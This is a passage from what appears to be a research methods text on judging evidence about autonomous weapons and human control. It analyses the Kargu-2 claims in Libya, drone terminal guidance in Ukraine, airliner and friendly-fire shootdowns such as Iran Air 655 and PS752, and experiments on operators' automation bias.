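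Performance figures need similar caution. Kongsberg, the Norwegian maker of the Naval Strike Missile, says there is close to zero probability that the missile will attack a civilian ship by mistake. To judge that claim, a researcher would have to know which ships took part in the tests, in what weather, and how closely they resembled the missile's stored targets. Makers also tend to measure the maximum range of air defence missiles against large, unmanoeuvrable aircraft such as tankers, so the range against a fighter may be much shorter. Companies and ministries rarely publicise failed tests, so a history of upgrades based on press releases will show fewer setbacks than there were.

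SIPRI tried to find at least three independent sources for every system and colour-coded the information by reliability. This is a good rule, but it is hard to tell whether sources are independent. SIPRI took its figure for the S-400, "more than 36 targets", from a Jane's reference book. Bode and Watts took theirs, "up to 36", from the website Army Technology. If both publications got the number from the manufacturer, there is only one source, and someone changed the number's meaning when repeating it.

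Grading each claim therefore makes more sense than grading each publication. A claim should get a high grade only if its source was in a position to know, had no obvious reason to mislead on this point, and did not copy the claim from another source already on the list. A brochure might then get a high grade for what it says about the type of camera and a low one for what it says about the operator's role. The grade should also record which version of the weapon the claim describes. The table below shows what different kinds of evidence can contribute.

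| Evidence | Most useful for | Main weakness | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's brochure or video | Capability: sensors, range, advertised modes | Written to sell, or to calm critics | Older versions of the same brochure |
| Official statement | Policy on approval and on permitted modes | Vague terms; covers only what the government wants to discuss | Doctrine, procurement papers, crews' accounts |
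| Recovered electronics | Capability: camera, processor, antennas | Parts may be missing or replaced | Several examples of the same model |
| Recovered software and logs | Capability and, with luck, enabled mode | Often encrypted or damaged; captors choose what to release | Independent copies and analysis |
| Strike video | What the weapon hit, and sometimes when it locked on | Shows selected successes; rarely shows who approved | Longer footage, satellite images, losses on the other side |
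| Operator interview | Enabled mode and actual use | Memory, secrecy, pride and fear of blame | Operators from other units |
| Unit instruction | What commanders ordered crews to do | Crews may ignore it | Logs, interviews |

### Evidence from the battlefield

Wartime evidence can reveal things about a weapon that peacetime brochures cannot, but each piece usually helps answer only a narrow question. In April 2020 a photograph on social media appeared to show a Polish Warmate loitering munition in Libya. Its maker, WB Group, confirmed that it was the dismantled fuselage of a Warmate, so the photograph was good evidence that the weapon had reached the country. But the photograph did not show who operated the weapon or whether anyone had launched it, and a Polish military magazine speculated that it had been damaged before use.

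Recovered software could reveal more than the fuselage. An analyst would look for code that recognises types of target, and then for a link between that code and the command to attack. Without that link, the software may only draw boxes on an operator's screen. If the memory also holds the settings for the last mission, they may show which mode was enabled. The chain of custody matters because the side that captured the weapon may want it to look primitive or lawless.

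Video is plentiful but one-sided. During the 2020 war, Azerbaijan's defence ministry posted footage every day and showed it on big screens in Baku, and it had good reason to leave out misses. According to Bode and Watts, public tallies of the wreckage show that loitering munitions contributed to heavy Armenian losses of tanks, artillery, radars and trucks, but do not identify which munition made each strike. Azerbaijan had an estimated 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers, and any of the three types could have made a given strike.

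If the operator received footage from a drone's own camera until impact, the video link was still working. The operator may still have been unable to stop the attack, because commands travel from the operator to the drone and may use another frequency. A full recording of the operator's screen would be more useful than the few seconds before the explosion, since it might show the person choosing a target, the software locking on to it, and any attempt to abort.

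Interviews are the best way to learn about habits that leave no physical trace, such as always launching in the same mode. Questions about a specific mission, such as "Who picked the vehicle?" or "What could you still do when the picture froze?", work better than general ones like "Was there a human in the loop?" because they are harder to answer with a slogan. A unit's written instructions help show whether an operator's account reflects an order or a personal habit, but armed forces rarely release them, and they release their own engagement records even less often.

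### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that a drone attacked people without human approval rests on one paragraph in a report of more than 500 pages by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021). The panel, which monitored an arms embargo, described the role of the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, in the defeat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar by the Turkish-backed Government of National Accord. The Kargu-2 weighs seven kilograms and has four rotors, a range of ten kilometres and a flying time of half an hour.

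The Panel reported that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons, such as the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" between operator and munition, which gave them a "fire, forget and find" capability.

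The "or" means that remotely piloted aircraft could have made most or all of the strikes. The next sentence, about how the weapons were programmed, implies that they had a capability and that it was enabled, but it doesn't describe any particular attack that used it. The paragraph also doesn't date any strike. It says that the pursuit came after the Government of National Accord announced its offensive on 27 March 2020, and the Panel didn't identify the transfer of the Kargu-2 to Libya until 27 May. The usual date of March 2020 is therefore less certain than it seems.

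Some later accounts claimed more than the UN had. Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* says the UN had "revealed" that autonomous weapons had been used there. The campaign quoted the key sentence with an ellipsis in place of the mention of unmanned combat aircraft, which presented one of two possibilities as fact. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* kept the word "may" but added claims that soldiers were killed and that there was no human input. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) was more careful, noting that the UN had not specified whether anyone was killed. The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces the passage in full, including the "or" between the two possibilities.

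Bode and Watts similarly found that the UN report did not state outright whether the Kargu-2 had harmed anyone or whether it was operating in autonomous or manual mode. They thought the report implied harm by referring to "significant casualties". In the report, however, that phrase most naturally describes losses of the Pantsir air defence systems named in the previous sentence. People may well have died with those systems, but the passage does not attribute their deaths to a Kargu-2.

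Statements by the manufacturer, STM, are equally hard to rely on. In 2018 it advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and showed the drone detecting and hitting a parked pick-up truck. After the UN report, its chief executive said the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button". Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* also reported the denial. Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed how it described the drone, not the drone itself.

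That is plausible, but the earlier advertising is weaker evidence than it seems. The 2018 video described the drone's "fire-and-forget" ability as working "through entry of the target coordinates", and a weapon that flies to coordinates a person has entered is not selecting its own target. The detection of the truck is more suggestive, although a promotional video does not show what the software would have done without an operator.

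Jamming might have given the operators a reason to use the Kargu-2 without a radio link. But most of the jamming that the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described was used against Haftar's forces, whose drones had been neutralised by a Turkish-made system called Koral. The Panel also listed an anti-drone gun supplied to Haftar's forces. Such guns usually work by jamming, so some interference with the Kargu-2 is possible.

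On the public evidence, the Kargu-2 may have been able to find and attack targets alone, and the Panel asserted that someone had programmed it to do so. Nobody has publicly established that it carried out a particular strike in that mode, or that such a strike killed anyone. The drone's software, its mission settings or testimony from the crew could establish this. A confirmed fatal strike would be an early case of an AI-guided drone killing without anyone's approval, but not the first killing by an autonomous weapon as defined here, since landmines have killed people that way for generations.

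The Panel's list of arms transfers also includes a Harpy among the weapons for the Government of National Accord's side. The listing shows only that the Panel thought the weapon had reached Libya, but the Harpy's capability is far less disputed than the Kargu-2's.

### What jamming does to supervision

A loitering munition's radio link carries pictures to the operator and commands back to the weapon. If an enemy jams the pictures, the operator no longer knows what the weapon is approaching. If the enemy jams the commands, the operator may watch a mistake happen without being able to stop it. Jamming satellite navigation may leave the weapon unable to determine its position, but the operator can still see and steer. Bode and Watts note that some munitions can then continue under manual control, with the operator navigating by camera.

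An operator can't veto an attack once the command link is lost, even if the manufacturer advertises an "abort" button. What the weapon does next depends on its design and settings. It might return, destroy itself, continue to fixed coordinates, follow a target the operator had already chosen, or search for a new one. The weapon selects a target autonomously only in the last case, but the other responses still differ greatly in how much control people keep. A researcher should record the response to a lost link separately from normal operation.

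Jamming also gives armies a reason to want more autonomy. The head of AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, has said that more autonomy will make its munitions less vulnerable to electronic countermeasures. Britain, Germany and the United States had all earlier started and then cancelled loitering munitions with a fully autonomous attack mode. According to SIPRI, controversy over autonomous targeting was a key reason, besides cost and technical problems. SIPRI also reports that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Heavy jamming weakens that objection, because operators may lose control of a remotely controlled weapon too.

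Some fail-safes need no radio link. If a radar that the Harpy is attacking stops transmitting, the munition breaks off and resumes its search. This avoids wasting the munition on a target it can no longer find, but doesn't protect a civilian standing beside a radar that stays on. Other weapons replace the radio link with a thin optical fibre that trails behind them, which radio jamming cannot interrupt. Both sides in Ukraine have flown drones of this kind, and their operators can see and steer until impact as long as the fibre does not break.

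### Lock-on and autonomous attack in Ukraine

Forces in Ukraine use drones that can complete an attack after losing radio contact, a capability usually called terminal guidance. The operator flies the drone towards the enemy and marks an object on the screen. Software then stores the object's appearance, finds it again in each new camera image and steers the drone to keep it in the centre. If jamming cuts the link near the ground, the drone carries on towards the marked object.

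A drone that does only this is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because a person selected the target. The machine controls the last part of the flight, as a homing missile does. However, the operator can no longer abort, and the software may switch by mistake from the marked lorry to a similar one beside it. The drone would then hit something that nobody chose.

How long the weapon flies under its own control depends on its speed and its distance from the target when the machine takes over. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers 500 metres in 20 seconds and two kilometres in 80 seconds. In 20 seconds a soldier might surrender or a civilian might reach the target, and in 80 seconds a convoy could drive into a village. A claim that "the operator always chooses the target" should come with that distance, the speed and the moment at which an abort command stops working.

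Many descriptions of weapons used in Ukraine leave these points unclear. Bode and Watts list the Lancet-3, the KUB, the Drone40, the Phoenix Ghost and the Switchblade 300 among the loitering munitions used there. They found references to AI for the Lancet-3, and signs of target or object recognition for the KUB, the Drone40 and the Switchblade. Recognition software may help an operator notice a tank while leaving the decision to attack to the operator. The Drone40's maker has promised that the weapon will always need human authorisation. That promise is compatible with recognition software, but it is difficult for an outsider to verify.

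The table applies the definition to the public descriptions. It includes the Harpy for comparison.

| Weapon or arrangement | Who chooses the target | Can a person stop it? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with terminal guidance | The operator marks one object | Only while the command link works | Lock-on to a chosen target |
| Switchblade 300, as advertised | The operator designates a target, which the munition follows if it moves | Only while the command link works | Lock-on to a chosen target |
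| Shahed-136 | A planner enters the coordinates of a fixed target | Uncertain; it may be able to receive new coordinates in flight | Strike on a chosen place |
| Lancet-3 and KUB | Unclear, since recognition software could advise or decide | Unclear under jamming | Unknown |
| Harpy | The user chooses an area and a type of radar; the weapon finds the individual radar | It needs no operator once launched | Autonomous weapon |

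The hardest cases fall between lock-on and search. Suppose a drone loses sight of a marked tank behind some trees. If it resumes the attack only when it finds the same tank, the operator has still chosen the vehicle it strikes. If it attacks any tank it finds in the next clearing, the operator has chosen only a type of target and an area, and the weapon has selected the individual vehicle. This second attack meets the definition, even though it began with a person marking a target on a screen.

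To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs evidence of what happens after a failed lock, which short strike videos usually omit. A recovered drone could reveal whether its software stores one object or a general class such as "tank". Bench tests could then hide the original object and present a similar one. Operators could say whether they use the function and what they are instructed to do when they lose the picture. None of this evidence would be enough alone. For example, the software may contain a mode that crews never enable.

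The answers can also go out of date quickly. In early 2023 officials at AeroVironment said the technology for a fully autonomous mission with the Switchblade "pretty much exists today". A software update could turn a drone that follows a marked vehicle into one that searches for vehicles, with no visible change to its hardware. The coding sheet should therefore record the software version where possible, and at least the date of the attack, before anyone applies findings from one batch of drones to the next.

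## Reconstructing accidents

Strike videos and brochures seldom show who approved an attack or what the crew could see. Accident investigators can sometimes find out, because they may obtain the system's recordings, the orders in force and the crew's testimony. Crews took part in the decision to fire in the accidents described here, so these cases are good evidence of how human approval fails but weaker evidence about unsupervised weapons.

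### The procedure

1. Put every event on one clock, in seconds where the records allow, and mark whether it comes from a recording or from someone's memory.
2. For each moment, write down separately what the aircraft was doing, what the machine displayed and on which screen, and what each person knew, said and heard.
3. Mark every point at which someone could have stopped the strike, with the information that person needed and the time left.
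4. Take each parameter and process on the coding sheet, change its value, leave everything else alone, and ask whether the missile would still have hit.

The timeline should begin well before the aircraft appears, because a decision made an hour earlier may determine how many seconds the crew has. Answers in the fourth step are never certain, so it helps to grade whether the change probably would have prevented the strike, might have, or probably would not have. The best evidence for a grade comes from another crew that watched the same aircraft under different conditions.

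*Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) sets out its evidence in a way that other investigators could copy. Fogarty, an American rear admiral, led the military inquiry into the loss of Iran Air 655. A naval laboratory used data tapes from the cruiser USS Vincennes to recover the airliner's position, height and transponder code, along with the buttons that console operators had pressed. Fogarty's team underlined events taken from the tapes, so readers can tell them apart from what the crew remembered. The most important gap is that the tapes did not preserve what the captain and his air defence adviser did at their own consoles.

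Official times also need checking. Fogarty gives 7 minutes 8 seconds from the first detection of the airliner to the missile's impact. General George Crist, who endorsed the report, gives 7 minutes 5 seconds from the same detection to the decision to fire. The missiles could not have flown eight nautical miles in three seconds, so at least one figure is wrong.

### Iran Air 655, minute by minute

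On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. Military aircraft also used the Bandar Abbas airport. Warships identify aircraft partly through IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which the ship sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Military and civil aircraft can both reply in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The Airbus replied only in Mode III, with the code 6760.

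The table follows Fogarty, but its first two rows also draw on two critical accounts, the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* and Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*. Times are in GMT, distances in nautical miles and heights in feet.

| Time | Airliner's distance and height | Events on the Vincennes | Who could have stopped the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:15 to 06:43 | Not yet airborne | A gunboat fires near the ship's helicopter; the cruiser races north, enters Iranian waters and opens fire on the boats | Captain Will Rogers or his commanders, by keeping the ship away |
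| 06:47 | 47 miles, just airborne | Radar detects the aircraft; an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; a check of the airline timetable finds no match | Anyone in contact with civil air traffic control |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II code and an F-14 fighter; the ship's main system holds only the civil code | Anyone who compared the two readings |
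| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 ft | The air defence adviser announces a plan to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner | The task force commander, who agreed but ordered a warning first; Rogers, by asking the officer why |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 ft | The aircraft reaches the announced limit and Rogers holds fire | Rogers, who used this chance |
| 06:53 | 16 miles, 11,230 ft | Soon afterwards, an operator begins telling the captain's team that the aircraft is descending | The air defence adviser, by reading the height on the console in front of him |
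| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,370 ft | Rogers gives the order to fire | Rogers |
| Under a minute later | 8 miles, 13,500 ft | Two missiles hit the airliner and 290 people die | |

### What might have changed the outcome

Giving the captain better information might have prevented the strike. The large screens in the ship's operations room showed the aircraft's position and the label "F-14", but they could not show its height in real time. Someone had to read the height from a small display on an individual console. Rogers did not normally use his own, because he thought his operators read theirs better. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's own data. Crist thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the false report was decisive, since an aircraft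 at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Because the three officers interpreted the same evidence differently, it supports only the conclusion that a better altitude display might have prevented the strike.

The F-14 label came from a flaw in how the IFF equipment worked with its operator. The identification supervisor selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, but the zone his console queried stayed on the airport for almost 90 seconds instead of following the aircraft, and a military aircraft on the ground there probably answered. Another operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the airliner again and received only a civil reply. He still became convinced that it was a fighter, and he later reported the descent.

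Once the contact was labeled, the crew had a particular fighter in mind and interpreted later reports accordingly. Crowe argued that the label made no difference, because without it the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He may be right about the ship's rules, but he overlooks the label's effect on the crew.

The crew also took the airliner's silence as a sign that it was hostile. The ship broadcast its warnings on distress frequencies, and Fogarty accepted that the pilot probably was not listening to those frequencies because he was busy with take-off and two air traffic controllers. American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the previous month, only two of them to commercial aircraft, so the crews had had little chance to learn how an airliner that missed a warning would behave.

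Keeping the cruiser out of the gunfight would probably have prevented the strike. Cox writes that Rogers had earlier moved the ship 50 miles from its assigned air defence station. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the ship's data show the gunboats turning towards it at 06:42, a minute after Rogers received permission to fire on them. Without that fight, Rogers could have focused on the aircraft and would have had less reason to think it was part of an attack.

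Extra time alone did not help. Rogers waited beyond the 20-mile limit and gained more than a minute, but nobody used the time to check the height, and the reports reaching him became less accurate.

### The reused track number

Rogers later offered an explanation for why several people reported a descent when every recorded height showed a climb. Ships' computers give each radar contact a number. The Vincennes's computer first gave the airliner the number 4474. The computer on the nearby frigate USS Sides gave it 4131, and the linked computers adopted that number for both ships without alerting the crew. The number 4474 then went to an American jet far away over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots.

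Cox tells this as fact. Fogarty had concluded that no "track crossover" occurred, because two aircraft never carried the same number at the same time. That does not rule out Rogers's explanation, since an operator who typed in the airliner's old number would have got the jet's data without an overlap. The tapes show someone on the Vincennes selecting 4474 for five seconds at 06:52. The aircraft with that number was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet, flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit, so the mix-up would also explain why some of the crew remembered a much higher speed.

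The U.S. Naval Institute objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the second 4474 appeared. That rules out the number only as a cause of the first announcement, after which he held fire. The timing is a bigger problem, because the system dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it. At six miles a minute, the airliner would then have been about 19 miles away, but the false heights began to reach the captain's team only after it had come within about 15 miles. The mix-up could have first suggested a descent, but it cannot explain reports that continued until the airliner was nine miles away.

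Fogarty suggested a simpler cause for those reports. The coordinator may have called out only the distance, and his listeners may have taken it for height. This fits Crist's description of the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, which is what people would hear if they took "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet. Fogarty also considered stress and "scenario fulfillment", the unconscious bending of evidence to fit an expected story. *The Vincennes incident*, a later article, tests the track-number explanation on Fogarty's data and presents it as one possible factor. More than one of these explanations could be true.

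### The view from USS Sides

The Sides was about 18 miles from the Vincennes and shared data with it. Its captain, David Carlson, heard that the contact was an F-14 but still judged it harmless because it was climbing, flying slowly and emitting no radar signals, and he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. Carlson and Rogers had both received the same misidentification, so that error alone did not make the strike inevitable.

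But the two captains were not in the same position. According to Fogarty's findings, the aircraft was flying towards the Vincennes and would pass to one side of the Sides. Nobody was shooting at the Sides, and nobody on board was reporting a descent. The comparison is good evidence that the climb was visible and that a captain could give it weight, but it does not show that Carlson would have held fire in Rogers's place.

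The crew of the Sides also had a chance to stop the strike. Its operators had read the aircraft's civil code, 6760, and the ship's last warning to the aircraft included it. Two operators recalled identifying a flight carrying pilgrims and telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it. Carlson told the U.S. Naval Institute that he learned of his operators' conclusion only after the missiles had hit. He had wondered why Rogers wanted to shoot, but assumed that a cruiser with better equipment "must know something I don't know". Cox is therefore probably wrong to write that Carlson had identified an airliner and kept it to himself. Carlson said he had judged the contact to be a harmless fighter, and he accepted some responsibility for not questioning Rogers.

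### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* attributes the loss to a battery that mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery had followed its self-defence rules and that the failure of the Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had contributed to the loss.

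The Patriot's own computer misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, whereas on the Vincennes the main system had the right data and the crew overrode it. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's criteria for such a missile were too broad, and that the crew had about a minute to decide. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked the wider air picture. The inquiry also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. A narrower target profile or a working transponder would probably have saved the aircraft. A better link to headquarters might have saved it too, if someone there had recognised the Tornado within the minute.

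On 2 April a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to a *Washington Post* report of December 2004, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the military concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an incoming missile. If all three groups saw the same radar track with the same computer classification, their agreement was not independent confirmation. A researcher should therefore trace what each group based its judgement on before counting it as a separate check.

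According to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, the Patriots destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, shot down the two friendly aircraft and targeted a third. Two of the eleven objects they are known to have destroyed were friendly. Calculating an error rate per aircraft would also require knowing how many friendly aircraft the batteries tracked and left alone.

### Ukraine International Airlines 752

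On 8 January 2020, Iran was expecting American retaliation for its missile attack hours earlier on bases in Iraq. An air defence unit of its Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at an airliner that had just left Tehran. All 176 people on board died, including 85 Canadian citizens and permanent residents, according to FDD (2021), an American think tank.

Iran attributed the downing of Flight PS752 to a 105-degree misalignment in the launcher's direction system. The Forensic Team's *Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, prepared for the Canadian government, worked out what the operator would have seen if so. The aircraft came from the airport to the southeast, but on the screen it would have appeared to approach from the southwest, the direction of Iraq. The operator could have been misled even if the radar tracked the airliner perfectly, because the system's reference direction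 was wrong.

People had several chances to notice this. The launcher had been in place for about six hours, and other flights left the same airport that morning. Any that the unit tracked would have appeared in the wrong part of the sky. The Forensic Team adds that directions from the command unit would probably not have matched the launcher's display. Experts consulted by the team said that even after launch, the operator could probably have made the missile miss by switching off its radar guidance.

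How long the crew had to find the misalignment depends on when it arose. Iran dates it to a short move of the launcher at 04:54, about 80 minutes before the strike. The Forensic Team doubts this because such launchers do not normally need realigning after a short drive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls the misalignment scenario plausible but says Iran provided no evidence for it. If Iran's account is true, correct alignment would probably have prevented the strike. Otherwise, we do not know what the operator saw.

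Iran's rules also required the operator to get permission from senior officers, and he fired without it. Evidently, nothing in the launcher enforced this rule. A lock that only the command unit could release might have saved the airliner, but it would have left the launcher useless whenever the link failed. Closing the airspace would have prevented the strike whatever the operator saw, but the Forensic Team found that Iranian officials had rated the risk of misidentifying an airliner as "low" and kept the airspace open.

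### Malaysia Airlines 17

Bode and Watts examine the downing of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 alongside these cases, but machine autonomy explains little of what happened. On 17 July 2014, a Buk missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. A Dutch court found in 2022 that the launcher had come from Russia and had fired from territory held by pro-Russian separatists. The court accepted that the crew may have believed they were shooting at a military aircraft.

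A Buk launcher can track and hit an aircraft without the system's separate surveillance radar and command vehicle, but its crew then lacks the wider picture they provide. The obvious remedies are to supply that picture, to keep airliners out of a war zone, or not to send the launcher at all. Reducing the machine's role in firing would not have helped the crew identify their target. The international investigators had not identified the crew when they suspended their work in 2023, so most of the coding sheet's rows on human-machine interaction would be marked "unknown".

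### USS Gettysburg

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, of the same class as the Vincennes, fired at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) reports that nobody suffered a major injury, and that the pilot of an F/A-18 descending towards the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman saw a missile rise.

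The Navy published a 152-page investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a rapid series of errors, preceded by a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy has a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire situation, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. The Navy's summary, reproduced by SeaWaves, cites a lack of integrated training.

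These jets belonged to the carrier that the Gettysburg was there to protect, and one was coming in to land, so other people in the group knew whose they were. Any timeline should list the near miss separately, because the interval between the two engagements would show how quickly the crew could discover a mistake and stop.

### Which failures recur

In most of these cases, information that contradicted the crew's judgment was available nearby. The Vincennes had the correct height on its own consoles, Iran's command unit could have compared directions with the launcher, and the Truman's crew knew which jets were its own. The information did not reach the person deciding, or that person did not look at it. The Tornado case fits this pattern less well, because the firing crew's own equipment gave them the wrong answer and they lacked the equipment to get better information from elsewhere.

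Agreement between people was also unreliable. Crowe noted that three others on the Vincennes had supported the report of a descent, but that it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The same doubt applies to the three groups who misidentified White's F/A-18.

Another recurring mistake was to take a missing reply as a sign of hostility. The airliner in 1988 did not answer the radio, and the Tornado's transponder had failed. A missing reply can mean that an aircraft is hostile, but also that its pilot is busy or its equipment is broken. The crews on the Vincennes and in Tehran were also expecting an attack, which made it easier to believe that the aircraft were hostile.

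The technical faults are much more specific to each accident. The IFF query that stayed on the airport came from the equipment on the Vincennes, the broad missile category was the Patriot's, and the 105-degree error affected one launcher on one morning. Fixing any one of these faults would not have protected the aircraft in the other accidents.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, has been shown in experiments and may explain part of the Patriot cases. Later studies of Patriot crews examined their training. Automation bias does not explain the Vincennes case well, because the crew believed one another over the machine. All of these cases are also failures, so they cannot show whether the same conditions were present when nothing went wrong.

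### Investigators with something to protect

One objection to this method is that investigators blame whoever is convenient, and much evidence supports it. Fogarty found no culpable conduct by American personnel, called the performance of the ship's Aegis combat system excellent, and held Iran partly responsible. Iran's report on flight 752 concentrated on the missile operator and, according to the Forensic Team, left out the failures of military command. Canada had lost many citizens and residents, and its foreign minister, Garneau (2021), called Iran "100% responsible" in *Remarks*. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) contrasts the US Army's uniform praise for the Patriot with evidence of possible chronic faults.

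Critics have interests too, which is a reason to check their statements but does not make them false. Carlson had publicly criticized the Vincennes in 1989 for its aggressiveness, as the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* reported, and his own ship had failed to pass on what its operators knew. Rogers's track-number explanation moves some of the blame from his crew to a computer.

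One check is to see where the timeline starts and what it leaves out. Fogarty's published report covers the last seven minutes in great detail. According to Cox, the Navy at first redacted the cruiser's entry into Iranian waters. The U.S. Naval Institute adds that the exact minute when the gunboats turned became public only when Crowe testified to Congress in 1992. Both omissions made the time pressure look less like a result of the ship's own actions.

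An accident report's recommendations can reveal causes that its findings play down. Fogarty reported that Aegis had worked as designed, then recommended studying whether the IFF query could follow a selected aircraft and whether the large screens could show height. Crowe also defended the system, but wanted more work on how its displays helped people make quick decisions. These recommendations make little sense unless the design had contributed to the error.

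Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve extra weight. The British government admitted that the Tornado's own IFF had failed. Canada's Forensic Team concluded that the Iranian operator had probably misidentified the airliner, although a finding of deliberate murder would have been more damaging to Iran. The US Navy published criticism of its own training after the Gettysburg accident.

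It also helps to separate what happened from who deserves punishment. Crist censured the air defence adviser for failing to check the recorded heights, but Crowe advised withdrawing the censure and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Crist and Crowe both accepted the heights themselves, so their disagreement over blame is no reason to doubt those figures.

A final test is whether a finding still has support without the sources that benefit from it. The airliner's climb in 1988 passes, because the tapes that recorded it came from the ship that had reported a descent, and witnesses on the Sides confirmed it. The 105-degree misalignment fails because the figure comes from Iran, which controlled the launcher and its data. The Canadian analysis shows only what would follow if the figure were correct.

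## Testing whether operators can exercise control

Experiments are the best way to find out whether operators with the authority to refuse a strike can use it. Researchers show many operators the same machine error, count how many catch it, and change one condition at a time to see what helps. Unlike accident inquiries, experiments can also cover operators who notice a mistake in time.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

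Automation bias leads operators to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no alert. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads them to reject a machine's advice when it is right. Crews have to avoid both tendencies, because an operator who refuses every engagement will never approve a wrong one but will also fail to stop a missile from hitting the ship.

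A more accurate machine can make its operators worse at catching errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people showed more automation bias with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen 500 correct target nominations in a row has little reason to study the next one closely. A weapon's good record in trials is therefore weak evidence that its crew would notice a failure.

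### Ways to test an operator

The most direct test is a simulator trial with planted errors. The operator reviews a series of the machine's target nominations, and only the researchers know which ones are wrong. Some operators should judge the same targets without the machine's advice, because otherwise a missed error might only mean that the target was hard to identify. The console must also show enough information for an attentive operator to find each planted error.

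In many experiments, participants give their own answer first, then see the machine's answer and can change their minds. This lets researchers see when advice altered a judgement. But operators of real weapons often see the computer's classification before they have formed a view. Committing to an answer beforehand may make people more critical of advice, so these experiments may underestimate automation bias in real use.

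To find out what operators know while they work, researchers can pause the simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions. They might ask which way the nearest aircraft was heading, or what the weapon will do next if nobody touches it. The answers help distinguish understanding from luck, since an operator can veto the right target for a bad reason. *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* applies this idea to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which requires someone to understand the system. It uses situation awareness and performance as objective measures of tracing, and concludes that good results can't establish the level of control unless the reasons behind them are also known.

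Other trials vary the workload or the time available until performance drops. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave participants ten or seven seconds to identify an aircraft and hid some of its features. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people watched several screens for hazards while wearing a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was. In one scenario eight vehicles surrounded their own, and in the other 14 drones flew around it at three heights. The scenarios differ in both the number of objects and their layout, so either could explain a difference in performance. A test of weapon operators should vary the two separately. If a crew caught 90% of errors at one target nomination a minute but only 40% at four a minute, a commander would know to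 forbid the faster pace.

Interviews can recover parts of an operator's thinking that a recording leaves out. The interviewer picks one past decision, goes through its timeline with the operator, and asks at each step what they saw, what they expected and what would have changed their mind. People who know how an event ended tend to remember having expected that outcome, so the interview should take place soon after the event and use the recording. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), 27 people supervised a simulated robot exploring a tunnel. After each of four scenarios, they rated their interventions as early, timely or late and explained why they had stepped in. Researchers could compare similar ratings from weapon crews with the logs to find operators who intervene too late without realising it.

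### What to count

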